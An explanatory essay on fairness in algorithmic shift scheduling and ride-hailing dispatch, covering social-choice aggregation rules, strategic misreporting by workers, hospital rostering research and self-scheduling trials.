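When *α* is small, people care almost entirely about influencing the machine. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this case. It shows that if a non-random rule gives every person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the rule must either restrict the machine to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. Under any other non-random rule, people will sometimes benefit from guessing what their colleagues will do and adjusting their answers.

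For example, Denise and four colleagues vote on a weekly pattern for their store, and a tie keeps the current one. Fixed days are worth $60 a week to Denise, a rotation is worth $50, and the current pattern is worth nothing. Two colleagues want the rotation and two want the current pattern. If Denise votes for fixed days, the rotation and the current pattern tie, so the current pattern stays. If she pretends to prefer the rotation, it wins and she gains $50 a week.

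Suppose the store first lets each person work the pattern of their choice for ten weeks, and counts their most frequent choice as their vote. To vote for the rotation, Denise has to work it for at least six weeks, giving up $10 a week. If the winning pattern will last only one week, pretending to prefer the rotation costs her $60 to gain $50, so she should be honest. If it will last 26 weeks, she could gain $1,300, and the trial would have to run for about five years to make pretending unprofitable.

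In a second paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a machine that maximizes the sum of payoffs. People reveal their preferences truthfully if they get a large enough share of the total benefit through their own actions. This condition fits an Uber driver, whose choice of hours mostly affects her own evening. Denise has more reason to distort her answers, because the program and her manager set most of her schedule.

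The first paper also shows that a machine can keep choosing badly for a group even when everyone honestly reports their favourite option, because favourites don't reveal how people feel about the alternatives.

### Should alignment work like an election?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader approach based on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. AI companies already combine preferences when they ask people to compare pairs of answers from a language model and fit a single score to all the comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly whom they ask, what they ask and how they combine the answers.

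The result can depend on how people's answers are combined. In one example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner. People may also exaggerate to influence the result. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third would honestly rate it 3, the average is 5, but the third can lower it to 4 by reporting 0.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, under ideal conditions, the standard scoring method ranks answers by how often people would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this scoring method a "hidden ballot box".

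Lee and colleagues used the same kind of formula but fitted it separately for each worker. If a store pooled everyone's answers in one model to save time, the schedules would probably suit most people fairly well, but one parent's inability to work mornings would look like noise in the data.

Scheduling is in some ways an easier case than language models. A store can ask every worker about a limited list of shifts, while an AI company has to generalize from a small group of people to millions of users and an open-ended range of answers. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that groups who disagree could sometimes have separate AI systems, but that wouldn't help two workers who both want the only Saturday off the store can give.

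### The principal who can switch the system off

These theories fit scheduling least well in how they treat power. An assistance game takes *W* as given, and most voting rules treat voters equally. In a store, the employer chooses *W*, may see how everybody voted, and can replace the program if it dislikes the result. The employer can also misstate its needs, for example by entering a smaller budget of hours than it can afford, and workers usually can't check.

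Suppose a new objective function would give workers schedules worth $500 more to them each week and cost the store $200 in wages. A program that maximizes total welfare would adopt those schedules, but the employer would be $200 worse off and could return to its old software. The employer will keep the new objective only if it gets the $200 back, perhaps through lower turnover or higher sales, or if a law or contract prevents it from switching. Gap, for example, kept two weeks' notice of schedules after its experiment only in the stores that San Francisco's law covered.

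## How can conflicting wishes be combined in one schedule?

Even when a store knows its workers' wishes and has agreed to count them, it needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one decision. Different reasonable rules can produce different schedules from the same preferences, and most give someone a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

### Four rules and three workers

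A, B and C work in a shop that needs one of them on the early shift, one on the late shift and one on the night shift, each for a whole week. They have scored the shifts as follows.

| | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Let *u*ᵢ be the score that worker *i* gives to the shift they get. Four common rules are:

- Largest total: maximize *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ.
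- Best outcome for the worst-off: maximize min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ).
- Largest product, also called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash: maximize *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ.
- Fixed limit: allow only schedules with *b*ᵢ ≤ *K* for every worker, where *b*ᵢ is the number of bad shifts that worker *i* gets in some period and *K* is the limit.

The shop has six possible schedules.

| Early | Late | Night | Total | Lowest score | Product |
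|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 22 | 2 | 200 |
| A | C | B | 18 | 3 | 150 |
| B | A | C | 16 | 2 | 96 |
| C | A | B | 15 | 3 | 108 |
| B | C | A | 17 | 4 | 160 |
| C | B | A | 20 | 4 | 240 |

Choosing the schedule with the largest total score puts C on nights every week until someone's scores change. Swapping A and C would lower A's score by 6 points and raise C's by only 4.

Maximizing the product of the scores also leads to that swap, because the product depends on proportional changes. A's score falls to 40% of its previous value and C's triples, so the product rises by a fifth. The worst-off rule also puts A on nights. The two schedules that do this tie under the rule, but a common tie-break based on the next-lowest score gives C the early shift.

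The total also depends on how generously people score. If C doubled every score, A would go to nights (26 points against 24), although C likes the shifts in the same order and proportions as before. The product rule's choice would stay the same, because every product would double. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) cites a result by the economist Hervé Moulin that Nash welfare is the only measure to satisfy many reasonable fairness conditions, under general technical assumptions. In practice, though, a single zero makes the whole product zero, so anybody can veto a shift by scoring it zero. If all three do this for nights, the rule can't choose a schedule.

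A fixed limit is the easiest rule to explain and check. For example, A, B and C have to take turns if nobody may work nights more than one week in three. But several schedules may meet the limit, so the program still needs another rule to choose among them.

The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a fairer schedule gives up:

price of fairness = (largest total − total of the fair schedule) / largest total

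*Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity* (2025) uses this formula for sharing an electricity grid. Here, choosing the largest product means a loss of (22 − 20) / 22, or about 9%.

### What happens when the employer's costs count too

Now suppose A earns a higher night rate, so putting A on nights costs the employer 3 units more than putting B or C there. The program could maximize

worst-off score − λ × extra cost

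where λ (lambda) is the number of points it will give up to save one unit of cost. With A on nights, this comes to 4 − 3λ. With B on nights, it is 3. Once λ passes 1/3, the program moves B to nights. If a unit is $10, the employer will keep A there only if one more point for the worst-off worker is worth at least $30 to it.

The employer could truthfully announce that its software maximizes the worst-off worker's outcome minus costs, and still decide who works nights by choosing whether to set the cost weight λ at 0.3 or 0.4. The product rule has the same problem. The cube root of the product, which is on the same scale as the scores, is 6.21 with A on nights and 5.85 with C. After subtracting the weighted extra cost, the program moves C to nights once λ passes about 0.12. The weight therefore determines whether anyone replaces A, although the rule affects who that is.

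*Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* describes a program for Toronto's care homes that fills as many shifts as it can before considering nurses' preferences. This order is easier to defend than an arbitrary weight λ between coverage and preferences, but it means the program never leaves a shift empty to satisfy a preference, however strong.

### Taking turns

The shop can also be fair over several weeks instead of in each one. The table shows four ways to fill three weeks.

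| Method | Who works nights | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total each week | C, C, C | 30 | 30 | 6 | 66 |
| Largest product each week | A, A, A | 12 | 30 | 18 | 60 |
| One week of nights each | A, B, C | 24 | 23 | 13 | 60 |
| Largest product of the three-week totals | A, A, C | 18 | 30 | 14 | 62 |

Choosing the largest product every week protects C but gives A every night shift. Rotation has the same total and spreads the nights evenly. Applying the product rule to the three-week totals loses only 6%, because the program can balance one week against another.

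*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) finds a similar advantage in an example about priority lanes on a highway. If the rule maximizes Nash welfare separately each day, everyone gets the same share of the lanes, however urgent their trip is. Over many days, people can in effect trade by using the lanes less on quiet days and more on urgent ones. A worker with a hospital appointment on Tuesday and no plans the week after could benefit in the same way.

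Rotation would not lower the total score if A, B and C had identical scores. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this for systems such as a ride-hailing platform with interchangeable drivers. For a broad class of fairness measures, the platform can maximize its own reward plus the drivers' average, as long as its policy doesn't favour particular drivers. For example, it could decide how many drivers go to each district and then draw lots to assign them. The guarantee concerns expected income, so some drivers will still be unlucky. The result also suggests that fairness involves a trade-off because real workers differ in what they want and where they are.

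Many employers can't use a strict rotation, because people have different skills and availability. Carried-over credits are more flexible. Suppose the program multiplies each person's scores by a weight, which starts at 1 and doubles after each week of nights that person works, and then maximizes the total. C works nights in the first week, then A, then C again, then B. Over the four weeks, the total score is 7% below the largest possible.

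The program has to keep track of more than the last week. If it gave double weight only to whoever had just worked nights, C and A would alternate forever and B would never take a turn. *A roadmap for integrating fairness in personnel planning and scheduling in hospitals* (Fuchs, Schimmelpfeng and Brunner, 2025) makes the same point about published methods that recalculate their scores from scratch in each period.

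### When people join or leave

If a scheduling program keeps a record of past shifts, new colleagues need a starting score. If the program favours whoever has the lowest accumulated score, a newcomer at zero will get the best shifts for months. With the doubling weights, a newcomer starts at 1 while colleagues may have reached 4 or 8, so the newcomer gets the nights. Starting new people at the team's average avoids both problems.

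An error of this kind can defeat the purpose of a fairness rule. In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) simulated a taxi dispatcher designed to raise every driver's average hourly income to the highest anyone had reached so far. When a driver with an unusually high average logged off for good, the target stayed at that level. The dispatcher could get closer to it by giving jobs to drivers who had worked few hours, because each job raised their averages more. Drivers with more than about nine days of active time got almost no work, and inequality in hourly income rose to more than five times its original level. Sühr and colleagues found that comparing drivers only with others who are currently active could avoid this.

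It is harder to be fair to people who leave. If C works several weeks of nights and then quits, C never gets the good weeks in return. The shop could pay out unused credits, as employers often do with unused holiday, or keep the cycle short enough that nobody builds up a large balance. In a store with high turnover, a promise to even things out over a year is worth little to workers who will probably leave before then.

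The schedule also needs a rule for absences. A worker who returns from a month's sick leave has worked fewer nights than her colleagues, and a program that counts only nights would assign her extra ones to catch up. Counting nights per week worked prevents this, although it doesn't make up for the extra nights her colleagues covered.

### Why honesty may not pay

The product rule puts A on nights only if A reports honestly. If A scores nights at 1 instead of 4, the schedule with the largest product (200, against 150 for the next best) puts C on nights and gives A the early shift, worth 10. A doesn't need to know anybody else's scores to try this. If all three score nights at 1, C also ends up on nights, so the product rule protects C only as long as the others don't exaggerate.

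Workers can also manipulate the other rules by giving false scores. Under the largest-total rule, C can avoid the night shift by scoring the early shift at 9 instead of 6. Under the worst-off rule, A's false score puts B on the night shift.

A better formula can't fully solve this. Gibbard's theorem implies that any non-random rule with more than two possible outcomes will sometimes reward people for misreporting their wishes, unless one person decides the outcome. The version for rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, applies when people may rank the outcomes in any order.

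Scheduling can get around the theorem because workers don't rank whole schedules in every possible order. If A cares only about A's own shift, A is indifferent between the two schedules that give A the early shift. When every worker cares only about their own shift, they can take turns choosing their favorite of the shifts that remain, so nobody gains by pretending to want a different one.

A, B and C can choose in six different orders. Each of them ends up on nights in two of the six. Rotating through all the orders gives an average total of 19.5, which is 11% below the largest total. A strict rotation in which the program knows everybody's true scores is 9% below it, so in this example the shop gives up very little of the total to get honesty.

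Choosing in turn works less well when everybody needs several shifts. If workers pick one shift per round, a worker can do better by taking a popular shift first and leaving a favourite that nobody else wants until later, so picking honestly is no longer always the best strategy. If each worker picks a whole week at once, they can choose honestly, but whoever goes first takes all the best shifts.

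Credits can also give workers a reason to lie. If workers earn credit whenever the program refuses a request, someone can ask every week for a day off that the store never grants, and use the credit later. Giving credit for working bad shifts instead prevents this, but then someone who likes nights earns credit for working them.

Little is known about how often workers do such things. Fuchs and colleagues found hospital studies in which staff were forbidden to coordinate their requests or were restricted in how they could enter them, but no comprehensive study of how vulnerable these systems are or whether the precautions work.

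### Equal budgets and the course-allocation method

Giving everyone the same number of points prevents one kind of exaggeration, scoring every shift high. If A, B and C each divide 100 points in proportion to their original scores, A has 50, 30 and 20 for the early, late and night shifts, B has 38, 48 and 14, and C has 46, 39 and 15. The schedule with the largest total now has A on nights, with 114 points against 113 for the schedule with C on nights. The original scores put C on nights partly because C's scores were lower overall.

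Even with equal budgets, people may divide their points dishonestly. A could get the early shift back by moving one point from nights to the early shift. People give up more by lying when the points have to cover a whole month, because a point A uses to avoid nights can't also help A get a Saturday off.

The economist Eric Budish proposed a more elaborate method in 2011 for allocating university courses, and the Wharton School adopted a version for its MBA students in 2013. For days off, it would work like this:

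1. Each worker gets a nearly equal budget of points, which have no use outside the system.
2. Each worker reports how much they value different days off, including combinations such as a whole weekend.
3. The program searches for a price for each day. At these prices, when everybody gets the best combination they can afford, demand should match the number of people the store can spare as closely as possible.
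4. Everybody gets the combination that the program found for them.

The budgets differ slightly so that the program can break ties. If two workers with exactly 100 points both want the only free Saturday above everything else, any price will be one that both can afford or neither can. If one has 101 points and the other 99, only the first can afford it at a price of 100. The store can draw lots for the larger budget and rotate it.

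The method also limits unfairness. A worker may still prefer a colleague's days off to her own, but she no longer would if one particular day were removed from the colleague's. The program finds the prices and buys the days for workers, so they don't have to guess how many points they will need for a Saturday.

Two of its strengths depend on conditions a store may not meet. Answering honestly is close to the best strategy when there are many participants, because one student among hundreds hardly affects a price. In a shop with twelve employees, one person's answers can change the price of a Saturday off by a lot. The prices also balance supply and demand only approximately. A university can often add a chair to a full course, but a shop that gives one too many people Saturday off may be unable to staff a till. A manager would have to correct such errors by hand, or the program would need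 extra steps to guarantee coverage.

### How hospitals measure fairness

Hospitals have to fill nights and weekends with the same staff month after month, so research on hospital scheduling has dealt with fairness more than most scheduling research. Fuchs and colleagues reviewed 97 papers published between 2013 and 2024, 77 of which put fairness in the objective function. The table shows which measures these programs optimize, and some papers use more than one.

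| What the program optimizes | Papers |
|---|---|
| The sum of everybody's deviations from a target or from each other | 34 |
| The result for the worst-off employee | 22 |
| A weighted sum covering all employees | 15 |
| The gap between the best-off and worst-off employees | 13 |
| The largest deviation from a target | 5 |

The most common measure adds up the deviations, so the total is four whether one nurse works four hours too many or four nurses each work one hour too many. A program that minimizes this total treats the two schedules as equally good. Squaring the deviations before adding them gives 16 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the program favors spreading the extra hours. Some of the papers do this, although it makes the program harder to solve.

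Minimizing the gap is flawed in a different way, because it can make people more equal by making the schedule worse. In the three-worker shop, the smallest gap comes from putting B on nights, A on lates and C on earlies, with scores of 3, 6 and 6. This schedule has the lowest total of all six, and its worst-off worker gets 3 when 4 was possible.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the formula. Working time is the most common measure, used in 57 papers, while 27 use employees' satisfaction or something like it and only two use money. Most papers rely on information an outsider could observe, such as hours or weekends worked, and only 30 use input from employees. Giving every nurse the same number of nights is easy to verify, but it treats a nurse who likes working nights the same as one who can't sleep during the day.

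Only 15 papers aim for fairness beyond the current planning period, although two studies in the review found that doing so makes a real difference. One of them showed that a program that plans each period separately can repeatedly burden the same employee.

Hospitals also disagree about who should count as equal. Fuchs and colleagues give the example of six physicians sharing 18 night shifts. Each could work three, or the two senior physicians could work none, the two juniors four each and the two residents five each. The Toronto program also used seniority. It gave a more senior nurse at least as many shifts, relative to the minimum for their group, as a less senior one, which was an advantage because nurses there wanted shifts. In one hospital study that let nine employees choose how the program should treat them, six chose equal treatment and three chose treatment based on their individual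 circumstances.

A fair formula also has no effect if planners don't use its output. In one study, a program suggested assignments that would correct past imbalances between doctors in training, but the senior physicians who wrote the schedules regularly ignored its suggestions, and the schedules were no fairer than before. By contrast, the Toronto homes used their program in three pilots.

### What nurses asked for and what a program did

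*Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) reports on four focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in German-speaking Switzerland. Eighteen of the 21 stressed fairness and participation, and 16 wanted flexibility, such as swapping shifts. Thirteen thought AI could make scheduling more efficient and fairer, while eight worried about its reliability or the loss of human oversight. Participants hoped that a program could act as a neutral arbiter and take account of recent unfair schedules. The participants were volunteers in group discussions, so these counts are weak evidence about nurses in general.

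Renggli and colleagues also built a small integer program for a hospital training unit with 35 staff, two of whom were doctors with fixed hours. It assigned as many as 20 people to some shifts because each of the 33 nurses had to work at least four days a week. That requirement adds up to at least 132 individual shifts a week, but the minimum staffing of eight people in the morning and three in the evening requires only 77. When they lowered the minimum to two workdays per nurse, the schedule became more efficient. No aggregation rule could have removed the extra shifts, because the hard constraints required them.

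The program penalized each shift that went against a nurse's preference. If it only added up the penalties, it used the largest-total rule, which could give one nurse most of the unwanted shifts. The paper describes no rule for spreading those shifts evenly, even though participants stressed fairness most. The researchers also seem undecided about the best technique. They recommend integer programming for fair allocation in their abstract, but in their table of methods they recommend constraint programming, which searches for schedules that obey complicated rules. Either technique can carry out a fair or unfair rule, so the choice between them matters less than what people tell the program to equalize.

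### Evening out income through dispatch

Dispatch is well suited to fairness over time because a platform makes thousands of small assignments a day. Individual taxi rides don't have to be fair as long as every driver gets a fair share over a month. Sühr and colleagues were among the first to apply this idea to ride-hailing, using a month of data from 2016 on 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs at a large Asian taxi company.

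The company always sent the nearest free taxi. The lower-earning half of its drivers received 28% of the income, and the top fifth received 40%. Sühr and colleagues doubted that drivers' abilities differed enough to justify this gap, and found no sign that drivers could easily earn more by waiting elsewhere.

They then simulated other ways of assigning the same jobs. Letting the drivers with the lowest total income choose first almost eliminated inequality in total income, but it reduced the drivers' combined net income by 41%. The average drive to a passenger grew from 1.6 to 4.6 kilometres, so on an average trip of 8.9 kilometres, the driver's net gain (paid distance minus unpaid distance) fell from 7.3 to 4.3 kilometres. Drivers who worked long hours also earned less per hour, because the program was equalizing total income. Ranking drivers by hourly income fixed this but reduced combined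 net income just as much.

An integer program that balanced drivers' hourly income against passengers' waiting time had no such drawback. It raised the drivers' combined income by 1% and shortened the average pickup by 4%, but it reduced inequality in hourly income by less than 1%. A version that ignored waiting time and aimed to equalize total income reduced inequality in total income by 13% without lowering combined income. Sühr and colleagues warn that part of the improvement for passengers was due to where drivers happened to end up.

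Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, worked out the maximum efficiency that could be lost by assigning trips more fairly. Their method starts from the most efficient assignment. If a driver's accumulated income is below a chosen threshold, that driver gets the trip they would have in the fairest assignment. Whoever held that trip then gets their own trip from the fairest assignment, and this continues until no two drivers have the same trip.

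Suppose the platform guarantees its worst-off driver a share *s* of the best result it could achieve for the worst-off. Lesmana and colleagues prove that the total value is then at least

2 / (2 + *s*)

of the maximum, after an allowance for longer drives to passengers. With *s* = ½ the platform keeps at least 80%, and with *s* = 1 at least two thirds. They also prove that no method can guarantee more in every case.

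The measured loss was much smaller. In a deliberately difficult test with New York taxi data, the fairest assignment reduced the drivers' total accumulated value by less than 6% and raised the worst-off driver's value from 51 to 328 (in seconds of trip time, minus the time spent driving to passengers). The total includes what drivers had accumulated before the test, so the percentage loss on the new trips alone was larger. In simulations of a two-hour rush with 2,000 vehicles, the loss was negligible, but the researchers made that test somewhat easier by starting the vehicles near likely passengers and removing up to 4% of the trips that ended where a driver could get stuck.

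Food delivery has slack that taxis don't, because a courier who is further away can ride to the restaurant while the kitchen cooks, without delaying the meal. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *FairFoody*, used this slack in a simulation with six days of orders from three Indian cities. They used the Gini coefficient to compare their method with one that minimizes delivery time. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same hourly income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it.

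| City | Gini, fastest delivery | Gini, FairFoody | Average delivery time, fastest | Average delivery time, FairFoody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.518 | 0.035 | 15.2 min | 15.4 min |
| B | 0.512 | 0.047 | 15.4 min | 15.5 min |
| C | 0.562 | 0.035 | 16.0 min | 16.2 min |

Income inequality among couriers came mainly from where in the city they waited for orders, rather than from working hours or time of day. Gupta and colleagues therefore let couriers take orders outside their usual zone, within a maximum distance. This would make incomes almost equal, and customers would wait 6 to 12 seconds longer.

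This may burden couriers more than customers. *Gigs with Guarantees* (2022) objects that FairFoody makes couriers work significantly more to deliver the same orders, because it sends people who are further away. Gupta and colleagues count all driving time as paid, including the ride to the restaurant, so a longer ride counts as higher income. They also say that couriers typically get a small fixed commission per order. Under that system, Tomasz would ride further for the same fee, and part of the measured equality would come from unpaid cycling.

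The most successful couriers would also lose many orders. In city A, a courier near the top of the income ranking would deliver 88 orders in six days instead of 205, while one in the middle would deliver about 52 instead of 29. Fair dispatch can't create work either. If 100 couriers log in when there are only enough orders for 64, it can only ensure they all earn the same low hourly rate.

### Work since 2025

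Recent methods make it easier to switch fairness on and off. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *RideSkill*, present a dispatcher for shared rides, whose code a language model writes and improves in advance. It can multiply each driver's matching scores by

*β* = exp(−*ρ* × *z*)

where *z* is how far the driver's accumulated income is above or below the fleet's average, in standard deviations, and *ρ* sets the strength of the adjustment. With *ρ* = 0.5, a driver one standard deviation below average has their scores multiplied by 1.65, and a driver one above by 0.61. At *ρ* = 0 the adjustment disappears. Zhao and colleagues report that it works without much effect on overall performance in a simulator built from New York trips, but they offer no theoretical guarantee.

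The formula uses accumulated income rather than income per hour. On a real platform, it would therefore give a driver who logs in for the last hour of the day priority over one who has been driving since morning. The earlier simulation put drivers who worked long hours at a similar disadvantage.

Other recent methods equalize different things. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) simulates 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan and measures fairness to drivers by how much their trip counts vary, so a five-minute ride counts as much as a trip to the airport. *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider-Order Assignment* (2026) penalizes uneven numbers of orders. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) has a language model make the assignments and favour drivers with lower past earnings. *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution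 of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini and Schierreich, 2025) studies how hard it is to compute a division that minimizes the largest burden on any courier.

These methods mostly treat drivers as if they all wanted the same thing. *HCRide* (2025) is closer to shift scheduling, because it applies a penalty whenever a trip takes a driver to an area they dislike. A dispatcher like this could learn that Tomasz doesn't want to cross the river and send the order to somebody who doesn't mind.

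None of these dispatch studies reports that a platform has adopted its method. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) advises against using its method without enough testing to ensure it doesn't harm drivers. The lead researcher on RideSkill works at a Huawei laboratory, and company policy prevents the team from releasing the code, which makes the results harder to check.

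Simulations also leave out how people react. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might refuse distant pickups and that passengers might reject a longer wait. If enough drivers refused, the losses from fairer dispatching could be larger than any of these figures. A platform could test this by alternating weekly between its usual dispatcher and a fairer one, and comparing refusals, waiting times and hourly income after costs.

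## What happens when workers share control of the schedule?

Self-scheduling gives workers more say over the schedule, but also more of the work of making it. They enter the shifts or free days they want and settle at least some of the conflicts themselves, whereas an aggregation rule can decide who gets Saturday off without any discussion among colleagues. Gap's swapping app, by contrast, let workers trade shifts only after a manager had assigned them. Most trials of self-scheduling took place in hospitals and care homes, where workers usually gained a sense of control, but the effects on their health were mixed.

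### A wish list in a German care home

In February 2019, Uhde and colleagues put a tablet with their scheduling app in one unit of the German retirement community, where fifteen people worked and management knew of no serious quarrels. Each worker could enter three wishes a month for a free morning, afternoon or whole day. A shared calendar showed which days colleagues had asked for. If the unit couldn't grant every wish, the app alerted only the people involved, listed the changes that would solve the problem, and left them to discuss it. The app had no field for reasons, so that workers could choose whom to tell why they wanted the time off.

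The unit's leader filled the remaining shifts, and a central planner, who was legally responsible for the schedule, could still change it. After two monthly rounds, the researchers raised the limit to five wishes and removed a button for marking one as a priority, because workers said all their wishes were usually important.

By early November, 11 people had entered 105 wishes and five had entered none. One person accounted for 26, more than ten of her colleagues combined. (The total includes 31 wishes for November, when a new leader let some workers use the planner's part of the app.)

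Part of the difference came from how far ahead people planned. The keen users checked their appointments two months ahead, while one colleague said she didn't know what she would eat next week. Nobody seemed to resent the planners, but some people held back wishes that mattered to them. One woman saw her partner only every second weekend, yet entered only one wish during the trial. She expected her colleagues to accept a request for a trip to a Christmas market, but said she was "too proud for that". Another worked on her birthday because she had already swapped a weekend and didn't dare ask again. The unit's leader found out afterwards and started a birthday calendar.

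Here, several workers asked for less than they wanted, although scheduling researchers usually worry that workers will exaggerate their wishes. A program that treats an empty wish list as indifference would give these workers the worst shifts. Uhde and colleagues suggest showing examples of acceptable wishes, such as a concert, and reminding workers to enter some.

### How colleagues avoided conflicts

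Nobody used the app's conflict feature in nine months. Workers checked the calendar first and moved private appointments away from days colleagues had requested. If two people needed the same day, they looked for cover from another unit or one of them offered to work a short morning.

The team had a rule that whoever worked at Christmas got New Year off, and vice versa. A Muslim colleague volunteered for the late shift at Christmas. The rule mattered more than efficiency to some workers. When the unit had one person too many for 1 January, a worker objected to giving that person the day off because that person had already had Christmas off.

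These methods failed only for a staff trip to the Oktoberfest. Too many people wanted to go, and the trip fell in the school holidays, when one colleague was already away. The general manager gave one place to the unit's leader and drew lots between two nurses for the other, but the nurse who won called in sick on the day of the trip.

Scheduling may be unfair even when few requests conflict. If people avoid days that already have a request, whoever plans earliest gets the first choice. The trial took place in a friendly team that could fall back on its old paper notebook. Uhde and colleagues didn't measure changes in well-being or how long planning took, so the study is better evidence of how people use such an app than of whether it improves their lives.

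### Negotiating or letting the software decide

In a follow-up study, *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2022), 94 healthcare workers imagined four conflicts modelled on those in the care home. In one version, colleagues tried to find a solution before the software intervened, while in the other the software decided alone. Neither version revealed who got the day off. The table shows how fair people found the process, from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair).

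| Conflict | Colleagues negotiate first | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| A worker could move her appointment | 4.85 | 4.10 |
| Colleagues could look for outside cover | 4.85 | 3.59 |
| Christmas, with a team rule | 5.51 | 4.15 |
| Company outing, no good solution | 4.49 | 4.44 |

Negotiation scored higher overall, and clearly higher in the second and third rows. People also expected it to be better for team spirit. But it made no overall difference to their mood, and in the last conflict it added almost nothing to fairness. Talking seems to help when people can find a solution that the software has no information about, and much less when someone has to give up what they wanted.

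Even the gain in the second row may not come from the negotiation itself. The people who negotiated were trying to get both workers the day off, while the others read only that the system would look for a good solution. People might give a similar rating to software that could find cover in other units. Since nobody in the study lost a real day off, the ratings don't measure how people feel after a negotiation goes badly.

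### Why a larger group gave up

In 2007, Lotte Bailyn and colleagues described a less successful attempt in a hospital unit with more than 70 registered nurses. As Uhde and colleagues recount it, the head nurse published a draft with the shifts of the few people on fixed schedules, and the others had to fill in nearly everything else. At first the nurses felt more in control and patient care improved. Then gaps appeared in the schedule, people stopped working together to close them, and the head nurse went back to the old method.

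Uhde and colleagues suggest that the extra work, a lack of cooperation and possibly the size of the group were to blame. Size matters because any two people may need to reach an agreement, and the number of possible pairs rises from 105 among fifteen colleagues to 2,415 among seventy. Workers also had far less to do with the German app. They entered only the dates they cared about, so they could ignore it in months when they had none, and somebody else was still responsible for making sure every shift was covered.

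### Results from whole hospitals

Finnish hospitals have successfully shared control of the schedule with employees on a large scale. Each ward agrees on rules, such as a minimum number of night and weekend shifts. Employees then enter the shifts they want into a shared three-week plan, adjust it with colleagues, and send it to the head nurse for approval.

Shiri, Karhula and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being*, compared 881 users of the software with 1,144 non-users after two years. Users were about a third as likely to report little control over their shifts, and 30% less likely to sleep six hours or less. Distress, general health and conflict between work and private life did not differ clearly between the groups. Hospitals chose which wards would use the software, and even after statistical adjustment the groups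 differed somewhat in how much control they had at the start. The researchers dropped 402 people for missing follow-up answers, all of them non-users, which could also have distorted the comparison.

A larger study, *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022), followed 16,488 hospital employees from 2015 to 2019 using payroll records, which aren't affected by employees' moods. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who started using the scheduling software with the change among similar people who hadn't. Long working hours and weekend work increased among users. By the third year, users also took 0.8 more days of short sickness absence, though only the 1,847 people who started in 2017 had used the software for that long. Turunen and colleagues consider the effect on absence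 negligible.

Workers who choose their own shifts may work longer hours to get longer breaks. Denise might volunteer for a clopening if it gave her a free weekend. She would lose sleep even though she chose the shift, so a minimum rest period remains useful when workers write the schedule themselves. Some of the Finnish staff also used a tool that checks a plan for problems such as short rests and long runs of night shifts, and the unwelcome effects were weaker among them. But they chose whether to use it, so they may have been more careful from the start.

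Evidence on such warnings is otherwise poor. Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026), in *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling*, surveyed 248 staff at two Swedish hospitals and concluded that people who got warnings worked fewer long shifts. But their published group averages show more warnings among people who worked long shifts, as one would expect if bad schedules trigger warnings. There is stronger evidence in the study that staff who felt supported and able to influence their hours were more satisfied with them and thought less about leaving. However, 82% of respondents said their unit had too few staff for healthy schedules, a problem that no method of sharing out shifts can fix.

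Other results are similarly mixed. O'Connell, Barry and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 studies in *The impact of electronic and self-rostering systems on healthcare organisations* and found mostly positive effects on satisfaction, retention and absence, though none of the studies was a randomized trial. Early gains can also fade. When London's Royal Free hospital introduced self-scheduling in intensive care in January 2018, the share of vacant posts fell from 33.6% to 27.1% by May, according to NHS England's *Improving joy at work*, but it averaged 32% over the following ten months.

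### Voting on the rule

Self-scheduling gives workers a say over particular days, but people can also have a say over the general rule, as in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh service that collects surplus food and must choose which organization receives each donation. Donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organizations and staff built models of how they thought the service should choose, for example when a needier neighbourhood was further away.

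For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, such as a shelter, a school and a food pantry that could all use a delivery of bread. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Borda rule then combines these rankings into one. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

| Model | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
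| Driver | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Staff member | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient | School | Pantry | Shelter |

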